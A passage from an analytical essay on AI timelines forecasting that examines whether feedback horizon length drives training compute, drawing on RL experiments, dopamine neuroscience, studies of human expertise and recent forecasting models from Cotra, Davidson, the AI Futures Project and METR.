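On easy puzzles, training mainly made the model more likely to choose correct moves it already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led the model to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. The success rate on a single attempt rose steadily, while the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts barely changed for the larger models.

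A model that picks the right move once in a thousand attempts, unlike one that never picks it, can learn from that success if it makes thousands of attempts. Making that many attempts is practical for a chess puzzle, but not for a project that takes a month.

The study also found that models pretrained on more human games gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. As the total budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter chess model. The two kinds of training therefore complement each other, at least at this small scale, so a larger share for reinforcement learning doesn't make human data unimportant.

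### Learning from actions without a reward

A model can also learn from its own actions before anyone supplies a reward. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with recordings of experts doing tasks such as online shopping and travel planning. At each recorded step, the model proposed several other actions, tried them and observed the results.

The researchers used the results in two ways. In the first, they trained the model to predict the result of each action, such as the error message after it enters an invalid date, and then to copy the expert. In the second, they had the model compare the results and write an explanation of why the expert's action was better, then trained it on the explanation and the action together. Both methods give feedback after a single step.

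The table gives success rates for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Copying experts only | With predicted results | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Online shopping | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Household tasks | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |

The two methods beat plain copying in all eight environments and with all three models. In online shopping, they did better with an eighth of the expert recordings than plain copying did with all of them. Models trained with these methods also performed better after later reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning straight from the pretrained model was unstable and gave the worst results on all three tasks tested.

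This is good evidence that extra feedback from single steps can reduce the need for expert recordings. The method works best when a bad action has visible consequences straight away, and less well for decisions like hiring a manager, where the wrong choice may look fine for a year. Trying several actions from the same point also requires an environment that trainers can reset.

### What human records leave out

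Records usually show what people did and omit much of their thinking. A model can supply the missing reasons, but they may be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on its own explanations of expert actions, without letting it try the alternatives, its success rate on online shopping tasks fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Explanations raised performance only when they drew on observed results.

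Records also become scarce as projects get longer. The 70,000 hours of Minecraft video are equivalent to 420,000 ten-minute examples but only 35 that last a working year. The guarantee for behaviour cloning depends on the number of complete episodes, so 35 episodes would provide almost no guarantee. A model may still learn a year-long project from its parts, if the parts resemble shorter tasks and somebody has recorded how they fit together.

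Copying also gives an AI system no direct way to outperform the people it copies. The Minecraft agent became better than those people at making iron pickaxes only after reinforcement learning, and AlphaStar needed reinforcement learning to get from strong amateur play to the top level. Both could practise in a fast simulator. A developer who wants an AI system to run companies better than any existing manager has no recordings of such management to copy and may have to wait for results from real companies.

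### What day-long tasks show

By late 2026, agents trained on human data and then with reinforcement learning could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. This rules out the view that every training sample must last as long as the task, which implied the highest compute requirements for training such an agent.

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP in training. For a rough calculation, suppose one of them has 100 billion parameters and processes 3.5 tokens per subjective second, which takes about 7e11 FLOP. Cotra's formula, with the constants from her video-game example, then gives about 1.1 trillion training samples. If each sample lasted an eight-hour day, training would take about 2e28 FLOP, at least 200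 times what Anthropic used. With 1e26 FLOP, the average horizon could be only about two minutes.

The model's size is an assumption and the formula's constants could be wrong by a factor of ten, but these two uncertainties together probably don't explain the whole gap. A two-minute average still allows for some long training, since about one sample in 200 could last a full day.

The success of these agents therefore doesn't show that long episodes are unnecessary. Companies rarely publish how long their training tasks are, and a task that takes a person a day may take an agent an hour, which makes it much quicker to practise. Some evidence suggests that agents can handle longer tasks than those they trained on. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that some recent models keep improving when they use more compute on a task than they ever did in training.

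Software is the most favourable case for human data, because so much code is public and tests can check new code quickly. Success in software is therefore only weak evidence that the method would succeed in work that leaves few records and takes years to judge, such as choosing which drug to develop.

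## How people learn skills whose results arrive late

People run companies, lead research groups and choose which drugs to develop, although a career allows only a few complete attempts at any of these. One argument for short feedback loops is that if people master such work after so few attempts, they can't be learning mainly from final outcomes, and an AI system might not need those outcomes either.

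It can take roughly 400 attempts to detect that a decision raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, but a scientist who finishes a project every two years completes only 20 in a 40-year career.

Long projects also provide feedback along the way. AI Futures Project gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook over twenty years by working on one stage at a time, such as programming the website, raising money or hiring.

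### Dopamine and early signals

Neuroscientists have found a possible early learning signal in dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release when an animal gets an unexpected reward. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from monkeys that earned fruit juice by touching a lever when a light came on. At first, these neurons fired in a burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, they fired less than usual when it was due.

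This pattern matches the temporal-difference error, which is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. An animal that waited for all its rewards before correcting its predictions would have to remember which predictions to change.

If the brain learns this way, the burst should move back from the reward to the cue in small steps. Several research groups looked for this shift and did not find it. Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues detected it in mice learning that an odour meant water was coming (*A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, 2020). The peak moved earlier in every mouse, by about 4 milliseconds per trial. In their simulations, a learner that waited for the outcome showed no such shift. The published version, *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses* (2022), reports the shift in both the neurons' activity and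 dopamine release.

At 4 milliseconds per trial, the signal takes 250 trials to move back by one second. It moved faster in experienced mice, but this process alone could not connect a decision with a result that arrives a year later.

### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose a different account. An animal that gets a reward searches its memory for events that come before rewards more often than chance would predict. This could take less work than predicting the consequences of every cue, because rewards are rarer than cues. The researchers ran eleven tests in mice for which the two theories make different predictions, including these:

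- Mice got drops of sugar water at random times. Under the prediction-error theory, the dopamine response should shrink slightly as they come to expect sugar, but it grew in every mouse.
- The researchers lengthened the delay between a tone and the sugar from 3 to 9 seconds. The mice learned the new timing, but their dopamine response to the tone did not shrink as the theory predicted.
- In a task with two cues before each reward, the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons between the second cue and the reward. Their temporal-difference model predicted that the mice would not learn, yet all of them did.

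Jeong and colleagues also saw no signal moving backwards. They accept that temporal-difference learning might fit their data under other assumptions about how an animal represents its situation.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) defend such a version in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Their mice learned that water followed an odour 75% of the time, and then got extra water between those trials. The mice licked less after the original odour when the extra water came without warning, but their licking did not change when a different odour came before the extra water. The original odour preceded half of all rewards in both cases, so a learner that only looked back from rewards should have reacted the same way both times. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* suggests another explanation, that the mice treated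 the two odours as similar, which protected what they had learned about the first.

The brain may use more than one method to link a late reward to earlier choices. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) describes rats searching a maze for rewards. Dopamine signals suggested that value spread step by step along the paths the rats had taken, and that they also inferred the value of other places from an internal model of the maze.

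An internal model could help much more with long delays. A manager who learns that a product failed because a supplier was late can trace the problem to a contract signed two years earlier, without learning anything from the days in between. But the manager still has to wait for the product to fail.

### Several timescales and rare rewards

Dopamine neurons also differ in how strongly they discount later rewards. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) recorded 50 of these neurons in mice that smelled odours which signalled water 0.6 to 9.4 seconds later. Some neurons responded much less as the delay grew, while others responded only a little less.

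A learner that uses several discount factors can separate the size of a reward from its timing. With a factor of 0.5 per second, one drop of water in one second and two drops in two seconds have the same value, 0.5. With a factor of 0.9, their values are 0.9 and 1.62. In simulations, these learners could also work out a reward's timing before their value estimates had settled. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports a similar range of timescales across brain regions in rats.

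The interval between rewards affects learning too. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played mice a short tone and gave them sugar water about a second later. The groups in the table differed in how long they waited for the next tone. The last column is the wait multiplied by the number of trials.

| Wait between trials | Trials needed to learn | Approximate total time |
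|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 1.5 hours |
| 1 minute | 94 | 1.6 hours |
| 5 minutes | 17 | 1.4 hours |
| 10 minutes | 9 | 1.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 3.6 hours |

With waits of up to ten minutes between trials, mice that waited ten times as long needed about a tenth as many trials to learn that a tone led to sugar. When only half the tones led to sugar, mice with one-minute waits learned after about 45 rewards instead of 94. Burke and colleagues explain this with the theory that animals learn by looking back from each reward to what came before it, which would give each reward more influence when rewards are rare. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* adds that, in this model, memories of earlier events also fade more slowly when rewards are further apart.

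These results seem to contradict Cotra's formula, in which longer samples do not reduce the number needed. But the delay between tone and sugar was the same in every group, so the experiment tested the effect of rare feedback, not late feedback. Linking a tone with sugar is also far simpler than learning a profession. Burke and colleagues speculate that skills requiring fine distinctions between sounds or movements still take a lot of repetition.

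### Feedback without an outside reward

Some animals can judge their own performance. A young zebra finch memorizes an adult's song and then practises for weeks until its own song resembles the adult's. In 2016, Gadagkar and colleagues played a distorting sound over one syllable about half the times an adult bird sang it, so that the bird seemed to be making mistakes. Its dopamine neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more when the syllable was undistorted. In 2025, Kasdin and colleagues found that dopamine in young birds rose after attempts that were closer to their eventual adult song than recent attempts had been. A bird can therefore get feedback on its song within a fraction of a second, even though the song may not win it a mate for months.

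People can use their own confidence as feedback. Guggenmos and colleagues (2016) asked volunteers to practise a difficult visual judgement without telling them whether they were right. Activity in the brain's reward areas followed the difference between how confident they felt and how confident they had expected to feel. The strength of this signal predicted how much each person improved.

Both methods depend on a good internal standard. The finch can compare its song with one it has memorized, but a new manager may have no clear idea of what good strategy looks like. Someone who feels confident about a bad decision may become more likely to repeat it, and language agents face the same risk when they are rewarded for rating their own work highly.

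### Teachers and deliberate practice

A teacher can supply the standard that a learner lacks. A violin student, for example, can find out during a lesson that a note was flat instead of waiting for an audition. The psychologist Anders Ericsson used the term deliberate practice for exercises designed to correct particular weaknesses, with immediate feedback and many repetitions. In 1993, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer reported that the best violin students at a Berlin academy had practised alone for about 7,400 hours by the age of 18, compared with 5,300 for good students and 3,400 for future music teachers. They concluded that practice explained most of the differences between experts and others.

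Later studies found smaller effects. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald calculated how much of the variation in performance practice accounted for.

| Field | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | less than 1% |

Practice also accounted for more of the variation in performance in predictable activities, such as running, than in unpredictable ones, such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Ericsson objected that many of these studies counted practice done without a teacher or immediate feedback. Using a stricter definition, he and Harwell estimated that practice accounted for 29% of the variation, or 61% after correcting for measurement error. When Macnamara and Maitra repeated the violin study in 2019, practice accounted for 26% of the variation, and the best students had practised no more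 than the good ones.

These are correlations, and talented students may practise more because they enjoy their success. Even so, the evidence for large effects comes mainly from fields with quick feedback. The low figure for professions may partly reflect poor measurement, but exercises may also be harder to design for choosing a business strategy than for playing a scale.

Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis found that feedback from other people improved performance moderately on average, but performance fell in more than a third of cases.

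### Prior knowledge

People also bring a lot of knowledge to an unfamiliar task. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They made a game where the player must collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a monster. Players got no instructions, and the only reward came at the end. The researchers then changed the game's appearance but not its rules or layout, and had a different group of 120 people play each version.

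| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space made to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| As above for empty space, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
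| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues removed | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone collected the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players did. Players had used the familiar pictures to find useful subgoals, even though reaching them brought no reward.

In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the familiar pictures and 6,500 without them. A reinforcement learning program needed about 4 million for either version. Removing the pictures closed only a small part of the gap between people and the program, but players still knew which way objects fall and what the arrow keys do. Similar knowledge probably explains part of the 100- to 1,000-fold gap that Hilton and colleagues estimated for Dota 2.

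The hardest version was probably harder than the 20-minute average suggests, since many players gave up and the time limit was 30 minutes. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, they struggled to finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

Prior knowledge can also stop people from exploring. In another small game, players assumed that reaching a princess was the goal, so they went straight to her and missed several hidden rewards. A program that moved at random earned almost four times as much as the players did.

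### What evolution may have contributed

Some of this knowledge may come from evolution. AI Futures Project argues that people benefit from hundreds of millions of years of "training" on long tasks, such as finding mates and avoiding predators. If so, counting only the few attempts a person makes in a career leaves out most of the training behind the skill, and an AI developer starting from nothing might have to supply that training too.

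Evidence from infants offers some support for this. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that babies as young as two months expect objects to move as connected wholes, while the ability to recognize particular objects quickly and accurately develops at 18 to 24 months. The kinds of knowledge that appear earliest were also the most useful in the game. However, early knowledge isn't necessarily inherited, since babies also learn quickly.

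Evolution has also shaped what animals find rewarding. In an experiment by Jeong and colleagues, mice licked eagerly at sugar water from the first drop. A taste for sugar works like a shaped reward because it gives an animal immediate feedback on food that may help it survive much later.

But the genome has too little room for detailed instructions for doing a job. It contains about 3 billion letters, or less than a gigabyte of information, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that genes must therefore specify general rules for wiring the brain. Those rules might still include an efficient way of learning, which Cotra expected would take a lot of compute to train.

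Developers may not have to repeat all of evolution's work, because the human records used in pretraining also reflect abilities that people inherit. We don't know how much of the human ability to learn new skills a model can acquire from those records.

### When experience doesn't lead to expertise

The argument from human learning also assumes that people become good at work with late results, but many don't. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had disagreed about how far to trust experts, agreed that intuition is reliable only if the work contains stable patterns and people have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Experienced firefighters and nurses can meet these conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts generally can't.

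Philip Tetlock collected political predictions from 284 experts over about two decades and found that, on average, the experts did worse than simple statistical rules. Long experience had given them confidence and detailed knowledge, but little ability to predict distant events.

Successful careers can make expertise look more common than it is. If 1,000 managers each made five independent decisions with even odds of success, about 31 would succeed all five times by luck. People who studied only those 31 managers might conclude that five decisions had been enough for them to master management.

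Managers can also overlook useful changes for years. In an experiment published in 2013, Bloom and colleagues gave Indian textile firms five months of free consulting on basic practices, such as recording defects, machine breakdowns and stock levels. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Running a factory had not taught many owners about these practices or convinced them that they would be profitable. Several of the practices worked by giving managers faster feedback. Managers who record defects every day can find a faulty machine long before the problem shows up in annual profits.

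## Whether a forecast can use horizon length at all

A factory manager gets some feedback from each day's defect count and some from profits years later, and nobody knows how to combine these into one feedback horizon. Some forecasters think this is reason enough to stop using horizon length to estimate training compute.

In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, written for Epoch in 2023, Pablo Villalobos examined the hypothesis that, for a model of a given size, training compute rises in proportion to the horizon of the task, as it does in Cotra's formula. He reached the "weak" conclusion that forecasters can't use the hypothesis in practice, because they can't measure horizons accurately or account for techniques that save compute, such as starting with easier tasks. He also called the evidence weak, and published a summary to get criticism before deciding whether to continue the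 work.

### Two ways to estimate a horizon

One way to estimate a horizon is to train models of several sizes on the task and measure how much data each needs. Villalobos thought only a handful of organizations could do this accurately, and only for training methods that already exist. He thought even they could make mistakes, and suspected that many of the exponents from OpenAI's 2020 experiments were wrong. Those exponents describe how data should grow with model size, and they varied widely between tasks. Chinchilla, a more careful study of language models, found an exponent of 1, which means that data should grow in proportion to model size.

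An error in the exponent also distorts the estimated horizon. Suppose one task needs samples in proportion to the number of parameters, and another in proportion to the square root of that number. With a million parameters, the first task needs 1,000 times as many samples as the second. With a trillion, it needs a million times as many. A researcher who took the ratio at a million parameters as the ratio between the tasks' horizons would underestimate the ratio at a trillion by a factor of 1,000.

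The other way is to reason about the length of the task's feedback loops. Villalobos expected the resulting estimates to be too high, because someone learning to run a company probably gets a lot of useful feedback in much less than a year. To correct the estimate, a forecaster would have to divide the job into shorter tasks and work out how much each one matters, and Villalobos knew of no reliable way to do this.

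Villalobos thought the hypothesis itself might hold for direct training, without shaped rewards or knowledge from other tasks. He also thought it more than 50% likely that data should grow in proportion to model size. When a commenter suggested that uncertainty about the exponent could change the number of samples by some 15 orders of magnitude or more, Villalobos replied that his argument didn't depend on this, and that the horizon would be hard to estimate even with an exponent of 1.

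In the same exchange, he accepted that forecasters could still spread their estimates over a wide range of horizons, as Cotra did, but doubted that anyone could improve on this enough to justify the effort. He leaned towards shorter horizons because researchers had already found ways to turn many long tasks into short training problems, for example by pretraining on text.

### Cannell's objection

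Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, made the stronger claim that if long horizons multiplied the compute needed for training, researchers would already see the effect and include it in their scaling laws.

Cannell considered two versions of the hypothesis that might still be true. In the first, the horizon stands for how rarely a learner gets rewards. He thought this wasn't a fundamental limit, because brains and advanced networks also learn by predicting what they observe. In the second, long horizons come from meta-learning, in which trainers let a model practise learning for a long time before judging it. He argued that meta-learning is optional, so developers would use it only if it sped up progress.

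Cotra's case for long horizons depends on the possibility that only meta-learning can produce a model that learns new skills efficiently.

Some scaling studies show an effect of horizon length. Hilton and colleagues, for example, found a straight-line relationship in their digit experiment. Studies of text prediction can't settle whether horizon length has an effect, because every sample in them has the same one-token horizon.

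### Pricing training in phases

Villalobos suggested dividing a training run into phases and estimating the compute for each from its own horizon. Suppose a developer uses 1e13 samples that last one second, followed by 1e7 samples that last 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The total is

(1e13 × 1) + (1e7 × 100,000) = 1.1e13 subjective seconds

If all 1e13 samples lasted 100,000 seconds, the total would be 1e18, or about 90,000 times as much.

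| Long samples added to 1e13 short ones | Total in subjective seconds | Compared with short samples alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.1e13 | 1.1 times |
| 100 million | 2e13 | 2 times |
| 1 billion | 1.1e14 | 11 times |
| 10 billion | 1e15 | about 100 times |
| 10 trillion | 1e18 | about 100,000 times |

The size of the long phase is the number of long samples multiplied by their length. A forecaster can reasonably guess the length, since an attempt at a day-long task lasts at most about a day. The number of samples is much harder to guess, and it could change the total by a factor of almost 100,000.

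Cotra's formula calculates the number of samples needed from the size of the model. Because the model is the same size in both phases, the formula would require 1e13 long samples even after pretraining. The phase method saves compute only if pretraining reduces that number, and someone would have to measure by how much. Villalobos thought fairly simple experiments could help, but he had not run them.

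The open model Olmo 3 gives a rough idea of how few scored attempts may be enough after pretraining. Its reasoning version learned from fewer than two million. Two million attempts of 28 hours each would add only 2% to the compute of the short phase above. But Olmo's attempts averaged less than an hour at human reading speed, and harder skills may need many more attempts.

### How much the horizon changes the date

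In February 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed Cotra's forecast and compared predicted with actual growth in effective compute, which is the compute in the largest training runs multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built a later version of her model, had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

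The table uses these rates to compare the effect of the horizon with the effect of faster progress. It starts from GPT-3, which used roughly 1e23 FLOP in 2020, and shows when effective compute would reach Cotra's median compute requirement for each range of horizons.

| Range | Median cost | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1e31 FLOP | 2034 | 2028 |
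| Medium | 3e34 FLOP | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long | 1e38 FLOP | 2047 | 2035 |

These dates are a simple illustration, because growth is unlikely to stay constant. Cotra expected it to slow after 2025, which helps explain why her overall median was as late as 2050.

Moving from short to long horizons delays the date by 13 years at the slower rate and by 7 at the faster one. For a medium horizon, the faster rate brings the date forward by 10 years. On these figures, the choice of horizon and algorithmic progress have effects of similar size, although Alexander wrote that the horizon hardly matters by comparison. The horizon would matter even more if growth slowed again before developers could afford the longer-horizon runs.

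### Why Cotra's forecast was late

The horizon had little effect on Cotra's headline date because she averaged over many possibilities. Her anchors included three ranges of horizons, the computation a brain performs while a person grows up and, as Epoch AI explains, the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out. Using only the anchor he considers most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the forecast.

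He attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by about 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not yet work directly on the whole problem. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like image classification. With corrected growth rates, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

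Alexander's dismissal of the shortest horizons is less convincing. He argues that AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, so the "seconds" anchor must be wrong. But he confuses what a finished model can do with how long its training samples last. Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis is that training on samples of seconds to minutes would be enough for a very large model, and her median estimate of the compute required is 1e31 FLOP. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's chief science officer said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP in training. Even if algorithms became three times as efficient every year after 2020, 1e26 FLOP would equal only about 7e28 FLOP in Cotra's terms, over 100 times too little to test the hypothesis at her median.

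The same month, a critic replied to Alexander that cancelling errors are a poor defence of the method. Averaging helps when several noisy estimates measure the same thing. Cotra's anchors were competing theories about what training requires, and if some were implausible, the process that produced them might have made the rest unreliable too. The critic compared this to an economist whose growth forecast looks sensible only because a prediction of the apocalypse offsets a prediction of help from aliens.

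The critic also argued that Cotra's model did not account for how reasoning models, which use more compute while answering, changed the way AI improves. Alexander considers that change too small to explain much of the error, because the forecast covers so many orders of magnitude.

The critic is right that cancelling errors don't validate the individual anchors, and Alexander allows that the cancellation may have been luck. An accurate date would therefore not show that Cotra had chosen the right range of horizons. The errors would not have cancelled if a forecaster had dropped only the long horizons or only the short ones.

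Other inputs also had weak support. Cotra based her estimate of how efficient algorithms were relative to the brain partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays a reader's point that these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

Because several inputs are this uncertain, a forecaster can get very different dates from the same model. Kokotajlo recalls changing the parameters in Cotra's spreadsheet to values he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked whether he had started with the date and then looked for parameters that produced it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

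### What later models use instead

Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's approach of estimating the training compute needed and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. It has no separate calculation for each horizon, but horizon length still affects two inputs. One is the compute needed for AI that can do every cognitive task, which he put at a median of 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The other is the gap between that and the compute needed for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, which he put at a factor of 10,000. Davidson expected AI to learn some tasks much earlier than others, partly because some need only short-horizon training.

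The total also affects how fast he expects the transition to be. With his median of 1e36 FLOP, he gave about a 25% chance that AI would go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in under a year. With 1e31 FLOP, Cotra's short-horizon median, the chance rose to about 40%.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) estimates the compute required by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of the coding tasks that AI models can complete, rather than by using the brain. A forecaster chooses the time horizon at which AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, and the forecasting model estimates how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon. The forecaster does not need to know how long the training samples are, because the trend already reflects whatever methods developers use.

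Time horizon is also hard to measure. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kokotajlo was unsure whether replacing human coders would take a time horizon of one month or 100 years. The forecast date of full coding automation also depends on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa writes that this parameter could move that date from 2028 to 2049.

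Kwa's own model leaves out time horizons and has 8 parameters instead of 33. It estimates what share of AI research and development tasks AI can automate at each level of effective compute. Kwa assumes AI could automate a quarter to a half of these tasks in January 2026, and the model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

In this model, the difficulty of long tasks still affects how fast work is automated. In Kwa's central range, raising the automated share from 50% to 73% takes between about 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. If tasks with slow feedback are much harder to automate, the true multiple will be near the top of that range or above it. Kwa identifies the link between effective compute and automation as one of the two main uncertainties in forecasting, and most of his parameter values are educated guesses.

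In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had come to see "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, and they doubted that any finite time horizon corresponds to full coding automation (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They added forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's programmers.

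Their simplest uplift model assumes that the speed-up beyond normal human pace grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working at 2 times their normal speed, that the extra speed was doubling every 5 months, and that full coding automation would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. If programmers were working at only 1.04 times their normal speed, roughly the lowest figure he considered plausible, it would take about 44 months. This large uncertainty about programmers' current speed changes the date by only about two years, although a slower doubling time would change it more.

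In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The main reason was a METR report suggesting that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. Leaving out horizon length therefore did not make the forecasts stable.

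Some newer forecasting methods extrapolate measures such as labour uplift, the share of research tasks AI can automate, and research taste, which is the ability to choose good experiments. Forecasters who use these measures don't need to estimate a training horizon, but they do have to assume that current trends will continue as the remaining work gets harder. If that work has slower feedback, progress could fall behind the trend. Research taste is the most informative of these measures about the effect of slow feedback, because a research direction can take months to produce results.

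### Counting the same improvement twice

A forecast that uses horizon length has to avoid counting some techniques twice. A better value function or a good process reward shortens the effective horizon, because trainers need less data to tell whether a change to the model helped. Such techniques are also algorithmic improvements, so a forecaster who assumes a shorter horizon because of them, and then applies a rate of algorithmic progress that already includes them, counts their benefit twice.

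Suppose training on long samples would take 1e34 FLOP with 2020 methods, and better algorithms reduce this 60,000-fold over ten years, to about 1.7e29 FLOP. Suppose also that shorter horizons account for a factor of 1,000 within that reduction. A forecaster who first lowers the horizon by a factor of 1,000 and then applies the full 60,000-fold reduction counts the shorter horizons twice and gets 1.7e26 FLOP. This error would bring the forecast date forward by about three years at the faster growth rate in Alexander's comparison and five at the slower one.

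Whether a forecaster can make a separate allowance for shortening the horizon depends on how they measure algorithmic progress. Cotra's main evidence came from image classifiers, which get feedback on every picture, so their gains could not have come from shorter horizons. A forecaster who uses a rate based on such tasks can still add the allowance. But a rate based on how much compute a model needs to complete long software tasks already includes any gains from better feedback, so adding the allowance would count those gains twice.

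Cotra's assumptions may already allow for some of the improvement from new training methods. She expected the compute required to halve every three years for short horizons and every two years for medium and long ones. She limited the total improvement to about 100-fold for short horizons, 1,000-fold for medium and 10,000-fold for long. Someone who keeps those rates and also shortens the long horizon to reflect new training methods may therefore count part of the improvement twice.

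The AI Futures Project's model avoids this error because it has no training horizon to shorten, but it combines progress in data with progress in algorithms. Lifland notes that the model implicitly assumes data keeps pace with algorithms. A company that buys thousands of new practice environments may get a better model without discovering a better algorithm. If developers run short of good environments for long tasks, a trend that combines the two kinds of progress will overestimate how fast AI improves at those tasks.

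A forecaster can avoid most double counting by choosing a base year, basing the starting horizon on the methods available that year, and including every later reduction in horizon length in the rate of algorithmic progress. That rate has to be measured on long tasks, because a rate measured only on image classifiers or text prediction would leave out the savings from shorter horizons.
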